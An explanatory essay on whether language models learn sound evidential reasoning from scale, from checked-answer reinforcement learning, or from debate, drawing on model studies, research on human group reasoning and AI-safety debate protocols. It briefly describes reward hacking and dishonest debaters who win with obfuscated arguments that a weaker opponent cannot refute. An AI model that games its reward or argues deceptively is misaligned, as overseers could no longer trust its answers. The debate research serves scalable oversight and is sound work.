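# Whether language models acquire sound evidential reasoning from scale alone or need interactive training such as debate

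## What sound evidential reasoning is, and how scale or interaction could produce it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. People ask ChatGPT and Claude, which both run on such models, questions that depend on evidence, such as whether a drug works, which of two news reports to trust, or what a set of documents shows. The models can cite sources and weigh one against another, but they do it unreliably, and researchers disagree about how to fix this. Some expect bigger models trained on more text to become good at it without special training. Others think models need practice, either on questions with known answers or in arguing.

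Sound evidential reasoning means looking for relevant evidence, judging how much each piece weighs and how far to trust its source, changing one's confidence by the right amount, and concluding no more than the evidence supports. Suppose a resident wants to know whether a factory has contaminated the town well. She looks up water tests as well as her neighbours' complaints. She looks for clean tests as well as bad ones, to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or favour evidence that supports what one already believes. She gives a laboratory's measurement more weight than an anonymous post. One bad test makes her more suspicious but not certain. If the tests show solvent in the well in June, she concludes only that, and not that the factory has been poisoning the town for years.

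A model can do some parts of evidential reasoning and fail at others. It may find the right documents and then ignore them, or update its beliefs on them and then fail to act on those beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of models playing games, therefore scores how a model's beliefs about its opponent change separately from its moves.

### Why a right answer proves little

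Most tests of language models count correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of work on model reasoning, separates reasoning performance, the outcome, from reasoning behaviour, how the system reached it. One study it reviews, by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver deduces from clues who lives in which house. The models solved instances by matching them to patterns from their training instead of working through the steps. This shortcut gives correct answers on familiar puzzles but fails on new or harder ones. Those models are long out of date, but a correct answer still doesn't show how a model reached it.

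*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) shows the same gap more directly. The experiment gave two older OpenAI models questions together with passages of differing quality, including "coincidental" ones that reached the correct answer through guesswork or a vague memory. On science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67% with no passage, 84% with a sound one and 85% with a coincidental one. A grader who saw only the scores would conclude that the model had used good evidence well in both of the latter cases. Kim and colleagues infer that the models fail to recognize unreliable evidence. That may be a little harsh, since a person with nothing better to go on might also accept a guesser's answer, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model accepted the answer for that reason or because it was credulous.

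Confidence can even rise as accuracy falls. When the same model received misleading passages alongside arithmetic word problems, its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the standard for changing one's confidence. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, lists its ingredients: a prior belief, the likelihood of the evidence under each possible state of the world, and the posterior belief that results. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

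$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

The term on the far right is the prior odds. The term beside it measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) and most textbooks call this term the Bayes factor.

Suppose the resident initially gives the claim against the factory a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then reports solvent in the well, a result four times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 4, or even odds, so her confidence should rise to 50%. A second laboratory, using its own sample and instruments, then sends in an equally strong report. Multiplying by four again gives odds of 4 to 1, so her confidence should rise to 80%.

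If the second report comes from a newspaper that reprints the original, rather than from another laboratory, she would expect the same words whether or not the factory is guilty, because she has already read them. The Bayes factor is 1, and she should stay at 50%. Reports that share part of their origin, such as two articles by journalists who relied on one informant but checked different details, fall between independent reports and copies. A reader who mistook the original and four copies for five independent reports would go from 20% to 99.6%. This hazard is common for a model that reads the web, where one press release can appear on dozens of pages.

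Under the rule, irrelevant evidence should not change confidence. Kim and colleagues use a definition in which evidence is irrelevant to a claim exactly when it leaves the claim's probability unchanged. But when they paired science questions with passages belonging to other questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence dropped from 85% to 71%.

Weighing evidence means judging its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule does not supply this number. A reasoner has to judge that it is, say, 4 for a laboratory's report and perhaps 1.1 for an anonymous post. Even sound updating does not guarantee truth. A reasoner who is rightly 80% confident will be wrong one time in five, so a single answer, right or wrong, does not prove whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

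### How models learn

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, producing a base model. "Scale" refers to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text and the computation used for training. All later training is called post-training. It includes imitation, where the model learns to reproduce good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

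Reinforcement learning with checked answers uses an automatic check to set the reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward, which is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics the check compares the answer with a known solution, and in coding it runs the program on tests. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, is not scored, so a model gets the full reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning is faulty. Yue and colleagues read the traces for six competition problems that a trained model had rarely solved, and found at least one correct answer with valid working for only four of them. A related danger is reward hacking, where a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the check without doing the task any better.

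In interactive training, a person, another model or an environment responds to what the model does, and the response affects what the model sees next. Debate is one form, in which models defend or attack an answer, with or without a judge (a person or model) to give a verdict. Models can also debate after training has ended, which does not change their parameters. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses debate in training to encourage models to compare competing solutions and revise errors after feedback from peers. It warns that more coherent debaters could also amplify biased arguments and overstate confidence.

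Training can be interactive without anyone arguing for a position. In a chess experiment from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model plays a move, the environment checks it and supplies the opponent's reply, and the model moves again.

### Three accounts of where the skill comes from

The simplest account is that scale is enough. Human writing contains many examples of people reasoning from evidence, such as court judgments, medical reviews and arguments over sources. A model that predicts such text well enough must capture how evidence bears on conclusions, and larger models predict it better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) provides the closest thing to direct support. Across a set of pretrained models, agreement with Bayes' rule rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (correlation 0.906).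 The correlation with training length was not statistically significant, and all the models changed their confidence by less than Bayes' rule requires.

Several experiments suggest that base models already hold much of what post-training appears to add. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single problem markedly improved mathematical performance, though one problem can teach almost no new knowledge. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that recovered substantial reasoning performance from 29 borrowed reasoning traces, while 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although all of these models had already gone through some post-training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small base model write solutions,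 but replaced its token with the one preferred by a reinforcement-trained version of the same model wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On a single attempt at 120 competition problems, the base model alone solved 10.0%, the base model with substitutions 18.4%, and the reinforcement-trained model 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. The substitutions affected more than 4% of the reasoning, though, because each one redirected everything after it, and the resulting solutions were nearly twice as long.

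Yue and colleagues make the clearest case that base models already have latent reasoning ability. They let base models and their reinforcement-trained versions attempt each problem many times, and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the base models led by about 9% of the problems at 128 attempts. This is weaker support than it seems for latent evidential reasoning, because the correct attempts were identified with an answer key, and sound evidential reasoning requires a model to tell for itself which of its conclusions the evidence supports.

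A rival view holds that checkable feedback is enough, without an opponent. If training rewards correct answers, it favours whatever reasoning reliably produces them, and on questions that depend on evidence this should include attending to the evidence. Defenders of this view can point to cases where reinforcement learning seems to add ability. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, though it also reinforced wrong moves. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions at up to 16 attempts. This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, in which base models overtook trained ones only at hundreds of attempts. A greater difficulty for the view is that many questions about evidence have no answer key, and where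 one exists, it checks only the answer, not how the model used the evidence.

The remaining possibility is that sound reasoning comes from arguing with others, since an opponent has more reason than a lone reasoner to look for flaws in the reasoner's conclusion. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of human reasoning (2011) gives this idea a psychological basis, and formal models of debate give it a mathematical one. The idea is most appealing for questions that have no accepted test of truth. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) addresses such questions, and the models it tested judged critiques hardly any better when they could "think" at length first. Solitary reflection may therefore not be enough for these questions, but this result doesn't show that debate would be. The project behind the dataset assumes that arguments help people decide.

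The claim that debate is necessary is much stronger than the claim that it helps. An experiment in which debate-trained models beat models without that training shows only that debate helps, and the claim in the title of *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) is of this weaker kind. Debate is necessary only if models fail without it however large they grow and however many checked answers they practise on, so one clear success by another route would refute the stronger claim. Pretraining text already contains centuries of recorded argument, so a base model that reasoned well would show that a model can do without arguing itself, but not that it could have learned from text in which nobody argued.

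### Why the best models do not settle it

The strongest systems cannot show which account is right, because their training combines scale with much else. In *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It trained the model on more than 100,000 processors, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, including reinforcement learning data, and Anthropic describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely cited index of model ability in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and users cannot switch its reasoning off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026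 AI Models* (2026). If such a model handles evidence well, people outside the company cannot attribute that to scale alone, because they cannot see what the same model would do without the rest of its training.

SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of gains. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5. If both are right, pretraining scale cannot explain the progress of those years. But neither claim is specifically about how models use evidence, so they are only weak evidence about what produces sound evidential reasoning.

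Shen and colleagues chose chess because the pretraining data of full-sized language models is too vast and mixed to trace a behaviour to its source, and varying both pretraining and reinforcement learning at that size costs too much. With chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, they could try 36 combinations of the two stages. Better-pretrained models performed better after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining made them improve faster during it. If language models behave likewise, it makes little sense to ask how much of a finished model's skill came from each stage.

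### What a fair test must control

An experiment that could separate the three accounts would have to meet five conditions.

- Every method starts from the same base model. Given the chess result, a debate-trained model with a better start could win on the strength of its pretraining.
- Every method gets equal computation. Three debaters who each speak twice produce six texts, so a solitary model deserves six attempts. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, asks researchers to report the total together with its division among model size, search, learning and feedback. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows one way to do the accounting, by converting reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens.
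- Every method has equal access to correct answers. If the judge of a debate holds the answer key, the debaters are receiving checked answers by another route, and their success may owe nothing to the arguing.
- The test measures the use of evidence as well as accuracy. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* correlates a model's changes of belief with those that Bayes' rule requires. A simpler probe would be the reprinted laboratory report: does the model stay at 50%?
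- The test includes a domain on which nobody trained the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models that had practised mathematics did poorly on coding and logic. A model that weighs medical trials well after training on medical trials may have learned about medicine; the same care with witness statements or shipping records would be better evidence of a general skill.

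## What studies of human reasoners suggest

The view that models need to argue gets much of its appeal from research on people. Mercier and Sperber think people reason mainly to justify themselves and convince others, rather than to correct their own mistakes. On their theory, reasoning works best in discussion and often poorly outside it, which would explain why adults often fail simple logic problems when they work alone.

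### The argumentative theory

Mercier argues in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) that reasons help people share information when they don't fully trust each other. People who believe everything they hear will often be wrong, but people who believe only those they trust will miss useful information. Suppose Sarah plans to take subway line A and Martin tells her to take line B. She may well ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working that morning, she can judge the reason for herself, and she will probably change her plan without trusting him any more than before. Both gain from this, which is why Mercier thinks evolution could have favoured an ability to produce and judge reasons.

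He then works out how people with such an ability should behave. Speakers who want to convince someone have little use for arguments against their own position, so they will mostly find arguments for it, which is confirmation bias. They will also be lazy, because a listener could raise many objections to almost any argument, and it takes less effort to answer the one she actually raises than to prepare for all of them. Listeners should be stricter, because poor arguments can mislead them. But they also lose out if they reject sound arguments, so a strong one should move them even when it goes against their own view.

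If people judge other people's arguments better than their own, they should reason best when they spend much of their effort on judging others' arguments. Dialogue helps because it brings them arguments they did not produce. Disagreement helps because people examine a conclusion more strictly when they don't already accept it. Mercier's predictions for each combination are these:

| | Little or no conflict of views | Conflict of views |
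|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | A person gathers arguments for what she already believes and barely examines them | A person torn between options picks the one that is easiest to defend |
| Hearing an argument without discussing it | A weak argument meets a firm opinion; she thinks of objections that nobody answers, and may end up more convinced than before | A strong enough argument changes her mind |
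| Discussion | Arguments for the shared view pile up, and the group may become more extreme | Weak arguments fail, and the best-defended view, usually the best available, gains ground |

So the theory's prediction that talking beats thinking alone applies only to people who disagree. Mercier adds that they must also share some incentive, such as wanting to get the answer right.

### The Wason selection task

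The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

The correct choice is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 7 might have a vowel on its back, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. The task therefore tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a claim false. Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people try to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples, tests the same thing.

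David Moshman and Molly Geil gave people the selection task in 1998. About 10% to 20% solved it alone and 70% to 80% in small groups, according to Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). A later experiment by Mercier and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 20% to 63%.

Some of this gain is arithmetic. If 10% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a random group of five will include at least one of them 41% of the time, and if 20% can, 67% of the time. A group that always adopted the right answer when one member had it would do far better than the average individual. *Reasoning as a social competence* makes the stronger claim that groups sometimes do better than any of their members. But even the arithmetic assumes that a group can tell which of its members is right, and it might instead follow whoever sounds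 most certain.

Trouche and colleagues tested this with other puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10. In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three such puzzles. After each answer they read a short printed argument from an earlier participant, without phrases such as "it's obvious" that signal confidence. When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched to it 45% of the time, and no student with a right answer switched to a wrong one.

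In further experiments, the least confident people were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident. When adults and ten-year-olds discussed puzzles in groups, the member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of them then solved a related puzzle alone. The last result is the most convincing, because someone who had only copied an answer would have nothing to apply to a new problem.

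Trouche and colleagues showed that people can judge arguments on their merits, but they chose puzzles on which argument was most likely to matter, so their results don't show that people usually do this. They also describe an earlier study in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Most questions about evidence also have no answer that one person can simply demonstrate to another. Mercier reports that discussion improves forecasts, medical diagnoses and judicial decisions too, but the scale on which he charts these gains stops at 1.3 times the individual score, while the scale for puzzles with demonstrable answers goes up to 3 times.

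People may learn to solve the selection task without discussing it. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007) describes experiments that replaced discussion with auctions in which participants had conflicting incentives. The bidders learned as much as discussion groups did and applied what they learned to new problems. The paper attributes this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. Payoffs for being right resemble the checked answers in reinforcement learning, so the result fits the view that feedback is enough about as well as it fits the view that people must argue. It also casts doubt on Mercier's condition that participants share incentives.

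### Teaching young people to argue

Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, and her colleagues have developed school programmes that provide better evidence that practice builds a lasting skill, which one good discussion cannot show. Students exchange typed messages with peers who hold the opposite view on a social issue, and later write essays on their own.

In *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking* (2011), Kuhn and Crowell followed such a programme for three years. Two classes totalling 48 children took part, and a comparison group of 23 had more conventional teaching, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Argue?*. The children who practised dialogue wrote better-argued essays on topics they had never debated. In *Dialog as a bridge to argumentive writing*, Shi, Matos and Kuhn found that after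 a year of dialogues, sixth graders connected evidence to claims better than students who had not taken part. These results support the programme as a whole, but they cannot show that arguing with opponents caused the gains, since the students also prepared arguments and had a new kind of lesson.

Iordanou and Kuhn came closer to isolating the effect of having an opponent. They gave 127 young adolescents the same evidence about gas and solar energy and had all of them hold electronic dialogues before a class debate. Students in one randomly chosen classroom argued with peers from the other side, while those in the control classroom talked only with peers who agreed with them. The students who had faced opponents used more evidence in their final essays, used it in different ways, and chose different evidence to look up. Some other difference between the classes could have contributed, since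 whole classrooms were assigned rather than individual students, but the comparison is otherwise close to what the theory requires.

In *Youth Apprenticeship in Reasoned Discourse*, Halpern (2022) tested whether arguing with a more skilled opponent helps more. Over four weeks, 64 adolescents held anonymous online dialogues, on subjects such as animal research, with partners who held the opposing view. For 26 of them, chosen at random, the partner in about half the dialogues was secretly an adult on the research team, who kept asking questions such as "How do we know?" The other 38 argued only with peers. Because every participant argued, the study cannot show whether arguing works better than other ways of learning.

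Halpern counted how often students used the strongest kind of counterargument, which attacks the link between an opponent's premises and conclusion. The average number of these counterarguments per dialogue rose from 0.14 to 3.48 among students who had faced adults, and from 0.12 to 1.38 among those who had faced peers. Part of the gap arose because the adult group said more in the final dialogue, about 20 distinct ideas against 11. As a share of ideas, the gap was smaller, at roughly 18% against 12%. Statements of evidence rose from 0.27 to 1.15 in the adult group and from 0.11 to 0.45 in the peer group, but the final difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

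In essays on a new topic, the students who had argued against adults made about two and a half times as many points against the opposing position as the other students, but did not differ significantly from them in their use of evidence. This is weak support for the claim that a skilled opponent teaches people to use evidence, at least within a month.

Another limitation of this work is that researchers scored the kinds of points students made, not whether the students reached true conclusions or changed their confidence by the right amount. A student who has learned to find evidence against an opponent may have become better at arguing for a side without becoming a better reasoner.

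### Doubts about the theory

People sometimes reason well alone. One or two in ten solve the selection task without help, and groups depend on them. Mercier replies that people reasoning alone sometimes give up an opinion because they can't find good enough reasons for it, and that people who have heard counterarguments in discussion reason in a more balanced way afterwards. Jean Piaget suggested in 1928 that logical reasoning is an argument we have with ourselves. Mercier's reply can explain why practice with others might improve solitary thought, but it doesn't show that every successful solitary reasoner learned that way. Mercier also grants that discussion among students mostly spreads and combines ideas that some of them already have, so somebody still has to come up with the right one.

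Groups can also be less rational than their members. Moshman accepts this, and stresses respect for reasons and for persons as conditions for doing better. Mercier replies that his theory predicts polarisation when people who agree talk to each other. This reply risks explaining every outcome after the fact, by crediting argument when a group does well and blaming a lack of disagreement when it does badly. Researchers can avoid this only by fixing the amount of disagreement in advance, as Iordanou and Kuhn did.

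The most important objection for training is that knowing why a skill evolved does not tell us how people acquire it. Even if reasoning evolved for argument, children might be born with much of it or pick it up by listening. When one speaker says a dog went a certain way because he saw it go there, and another only repeats the claim, three-year-olds already prefer the first. Mercier himself lists how people learn to produce arguments as an open question.

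Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, provide evidence that people can benefit from an argument without joining it. They showed 70 adults a video about immigration in which two actors with opposing views either debated or presented nearly identical ideas in separate speeches. The adults then explained their own position. All of them favoured letting people brought to the United States illegally as children stay. Of those who had watched the debate, 46% considered both letting people stay and sending them back, compared with 29% of those who had watched the speeches, and 20% directly connected opposing reasons, compared with 6%. Follow-up questions about people's own views tended to make their answers simpler, so reflection without an opponent did not have the same effect. The study measured how full people's explanations were immediately after one short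 video, but did not test whether anybody became a better judge of evidence.

### From people to language models

Pretraining text is full of recorded arguments. If adults can benefit from watching a debate, a model might benefit from learning to predict millions of debates. On this reading, the evidence that argument helps people reason supports the case for scale, because a model could learn from arguments it took no part in.

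But the adults who watched the video could already judge reasons, and they could use what they heard to enrich their own views. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer said next, so when the next line is a bad argument, the model scores better by predicting it than by supplying a good one. If Mercier is right about speakers, much of this text also comes from biased and lazy reasoning. People are stricter when they judge other people's arguments, but they do this largely in their heads and often leave no record of why they changed their minds. A model could therefore learn the form of an argument, with its evidence, objections and concessions, without learning which evidence is stronger.

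More knowledge does not necessarily reduce this bias. Mercier cites studies in which the best reasoners or the most knowledgeable people were the most biased, presumably because they were better at defending what they already believed. Something similar could happen with larger models. But a model has no reputation to protect and no obvious reason to save effort as a speaker does, so the causes that the theory gives for human bias may be absent. If they are, the theory gives no reason to think that an opponent would reduce a model's bias.

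The theory also gives a reason to doubt some kinds of debate training. Copies of one model are trained on the same text and may make the same mistakes, which makes them more like a group of like-minded friends than opponents. Debate between them should help mainly where they reach different answers. It might then pick out a correct answer from many attempts, which Yue and colleagues needed an answer key to do.

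Direct evidence has to come from experiments on models. In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier (2025) says that discussions between chatbots appear to reproduce the benefits of discussion between people, but he cites only one study for this. Pecher has since tested the theory with models, and other researchers have looked for dialogue-like reasoning inside a single model. The puzzles used on people are of limited use for testing models, because the selection task and its solution appear in many textbooks and web pages. A model that picks the E and the 7 may only be repeating an answer from its training data.

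## What mathematical models of debate prove about learning

Mercier's theory gives a psychological reason to expect argument to improve reasoning. The mathematical case for debate began instead with the problem of how people can check the work of an AI system more capable than they are. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two systems argue before a human judge, who only has to decide which gave the most true and useful information.

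### The debate game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether that is true in a given setting.

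In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice and Bob follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. If both are strong debaters, the way that line ends is evidence about all the lines they could have followed.

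To prove something about this game, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In a debate of two statements, Alice is right if there is a statement she can make such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge sides with her. The best holiday is a destination such that, for every rival, the judge prefers the first. With 100 destinations, a judge working alone would need 99 comparisons to find the best. In a debate between perfect players she makes one, because Bob has already looked for the strongest rival. Longer debates continue the alternation:

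$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1$$

Here q is the question, the x's are the statements, H is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. One example is deciding who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has the alternating form above, so for each one there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE includes problems far beyond what such a judge could solve alone.

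A small version of one of their examples shows how a weak judge can manage this. There are six primes between 1 and 16, but Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her figures must add up to seven, so at least one must be false. She says there are four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, where there are really two. Bob points to the second half, and Alice must split it in the same way. After four splits, she is left claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime. The judge checks that number, and Alice loses. For numbers up to a trillion, 40 splits are enough.

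Many questions about evidence depend on several weak considerations together, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but perhaps not in general. Independent reports are an easy case because the logarithms of their Bayes factors add. Reports that copy one another are harder because the weight of each depends on which others the judge has already counted.

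### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob had to know the true count in each half. The proof allows this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit the limits of a real one. For example, Alice might claim that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. A fast test shows that it is not, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere, but to win he must point to a range that contains a factor, and neither of them can find one.

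Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. It adds that the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem, but only by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

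In their own protocol, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to Bob's error. They repeat this process with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Because there is no human judgment before the last round, the protocol checks whether the probability Bob gave a claim is consistent with his probabilities for its parts.

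Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, in which case his estimate is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. This kind of debate is closer to evidential reasoning than an ordinary debate, because Bob does well by being as confident as he has reason to be.

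### Stable arguments

However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest Alice success only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies are sound and support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66, about one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority, and ρ is 50. In a mathematical proof where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. When an argument is unstable, a dishonest Alice still gains nothing on average, but an honest Alice may lose. The first version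 of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a 2026 revision corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob then either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most. If there are 66 supporting studies and Alice is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of them must be unsound or unsupportive, so Bob picks one of these about one time in four, even without knowing which they are. If arguments run three levels deep with ρ at 4, he exposes a false claim in at least one in 64 debates. About 190 debates therefore give him a 95% chance of catching it, whereas checking everything would mean judging nearly a million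 items.

The new guarantee is also stronger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that Bob can do well on average over many questions, with a strategy tailored to Alice's. Li and colleagues show that he can do well on every question, and that honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters can consult but not inspect.

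Both protocols start from an agreed rule for how subclaims bear on the main claim, such as a majority vote of studies. Choosing that rule is much of what makes weighing evidence difficult. If 40 of the 66 studies analysed the same patients, a majority vote would count the same evidence 40 times, though each study may be sound. A debate about any one study would not reveal this.

### From a winning strategy to a trained model

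*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that the side with the correct answer has an efficient strategy that scores higher, and offers this as a justification for self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. But a strategy can exist without anyone finding it, as is the case with perfect play in chess, so the proof does not show that training will produce an honest model.

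The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrates the gap. They construct Bob with a procedure that repeatedly compares his probabilities with the true answers, and they point out that nobody could run it because the true answers are out of reach. The proof establishes that a reasonably small program for Bob exists, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training would find it. Researchers have begun to train such debaters. The guarantee for an honest Alice also assumes that she can already answer every subclaim correctly. Debate then gives her a reason to use that ability, which could have come from pretraining.

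Irving and colleagues also worried that training might reach honest play but not stay there. Both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to the first debater that lies again. Their only experiment could not test this because it did not train the debaters. The debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, and a search program with full access to the judge chose their moves.

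### Learning from verdicts alone

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier theory for ignoring how debaters learn to win. In its model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer and argues for it, a Responder argues back, and a judge gives a verdict. At the start, the debaters know only a set of standards that the judge might have. The correct answer is the one for which the Proposer has arguments that no reply can defeat.

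A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is incorrect. The debaters aren't told which rounds were mistakes. They see only the verdicts, and even a faultless judge can give a wrong verdict if the debaters argue badly.

In earlier theory, each debater tries to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. This goal gives the Responder no guidance, because she loses every round against a Proposer who is always right and argues perfectly. Every strategy therefore has the same worst case and counts as optimal, even one that never challenges anything. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one repeated question and two possible arguments. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and never correcting it, which leads to at least 50 mistakes on average over 200 rounds. If the Responder instead minimizes her regret, which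 counts only the losses she could have avoided, the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Failure is still possible even when regret is the criterion. In another example, one question recurs, and the judge decides it correctly whatever anyone argues. All the other questions are new. The debaters know that the answer to each of these is no, but the Proposer must guess which of two arguments will survive a reply.

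Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because they answer no to every new question and learn the answer to the recurring one from a single verdict. An opposed Proposer tries to limit its losses in the worst case, a stream of new questions, where it must expect to lose half the rounds. Guessing at random on the recurring question loses no more than half the rounds on average, so a Proposer that guesses forever still counts as optimal, even though it is wrong half the time when the recurring question is the only one that comes up.

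Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where opposed debaters cannot learn, which is too strong. A Proposer that remembered the first verdict would have the same worst case and make at most one mistake, so the objective allows debaters to fail but does not force them to.

Debaters who cooperate in this model still argue, since the Responder raises objections in good faith, but good faith may not be enough to reach the truth. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) modelled pairs of debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. When each debater chose the strategy that suited them best, the pair could end up less accurate, and a stronger desire for truth sometimes made the outcome worse.

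### The cost of wrong verdicts

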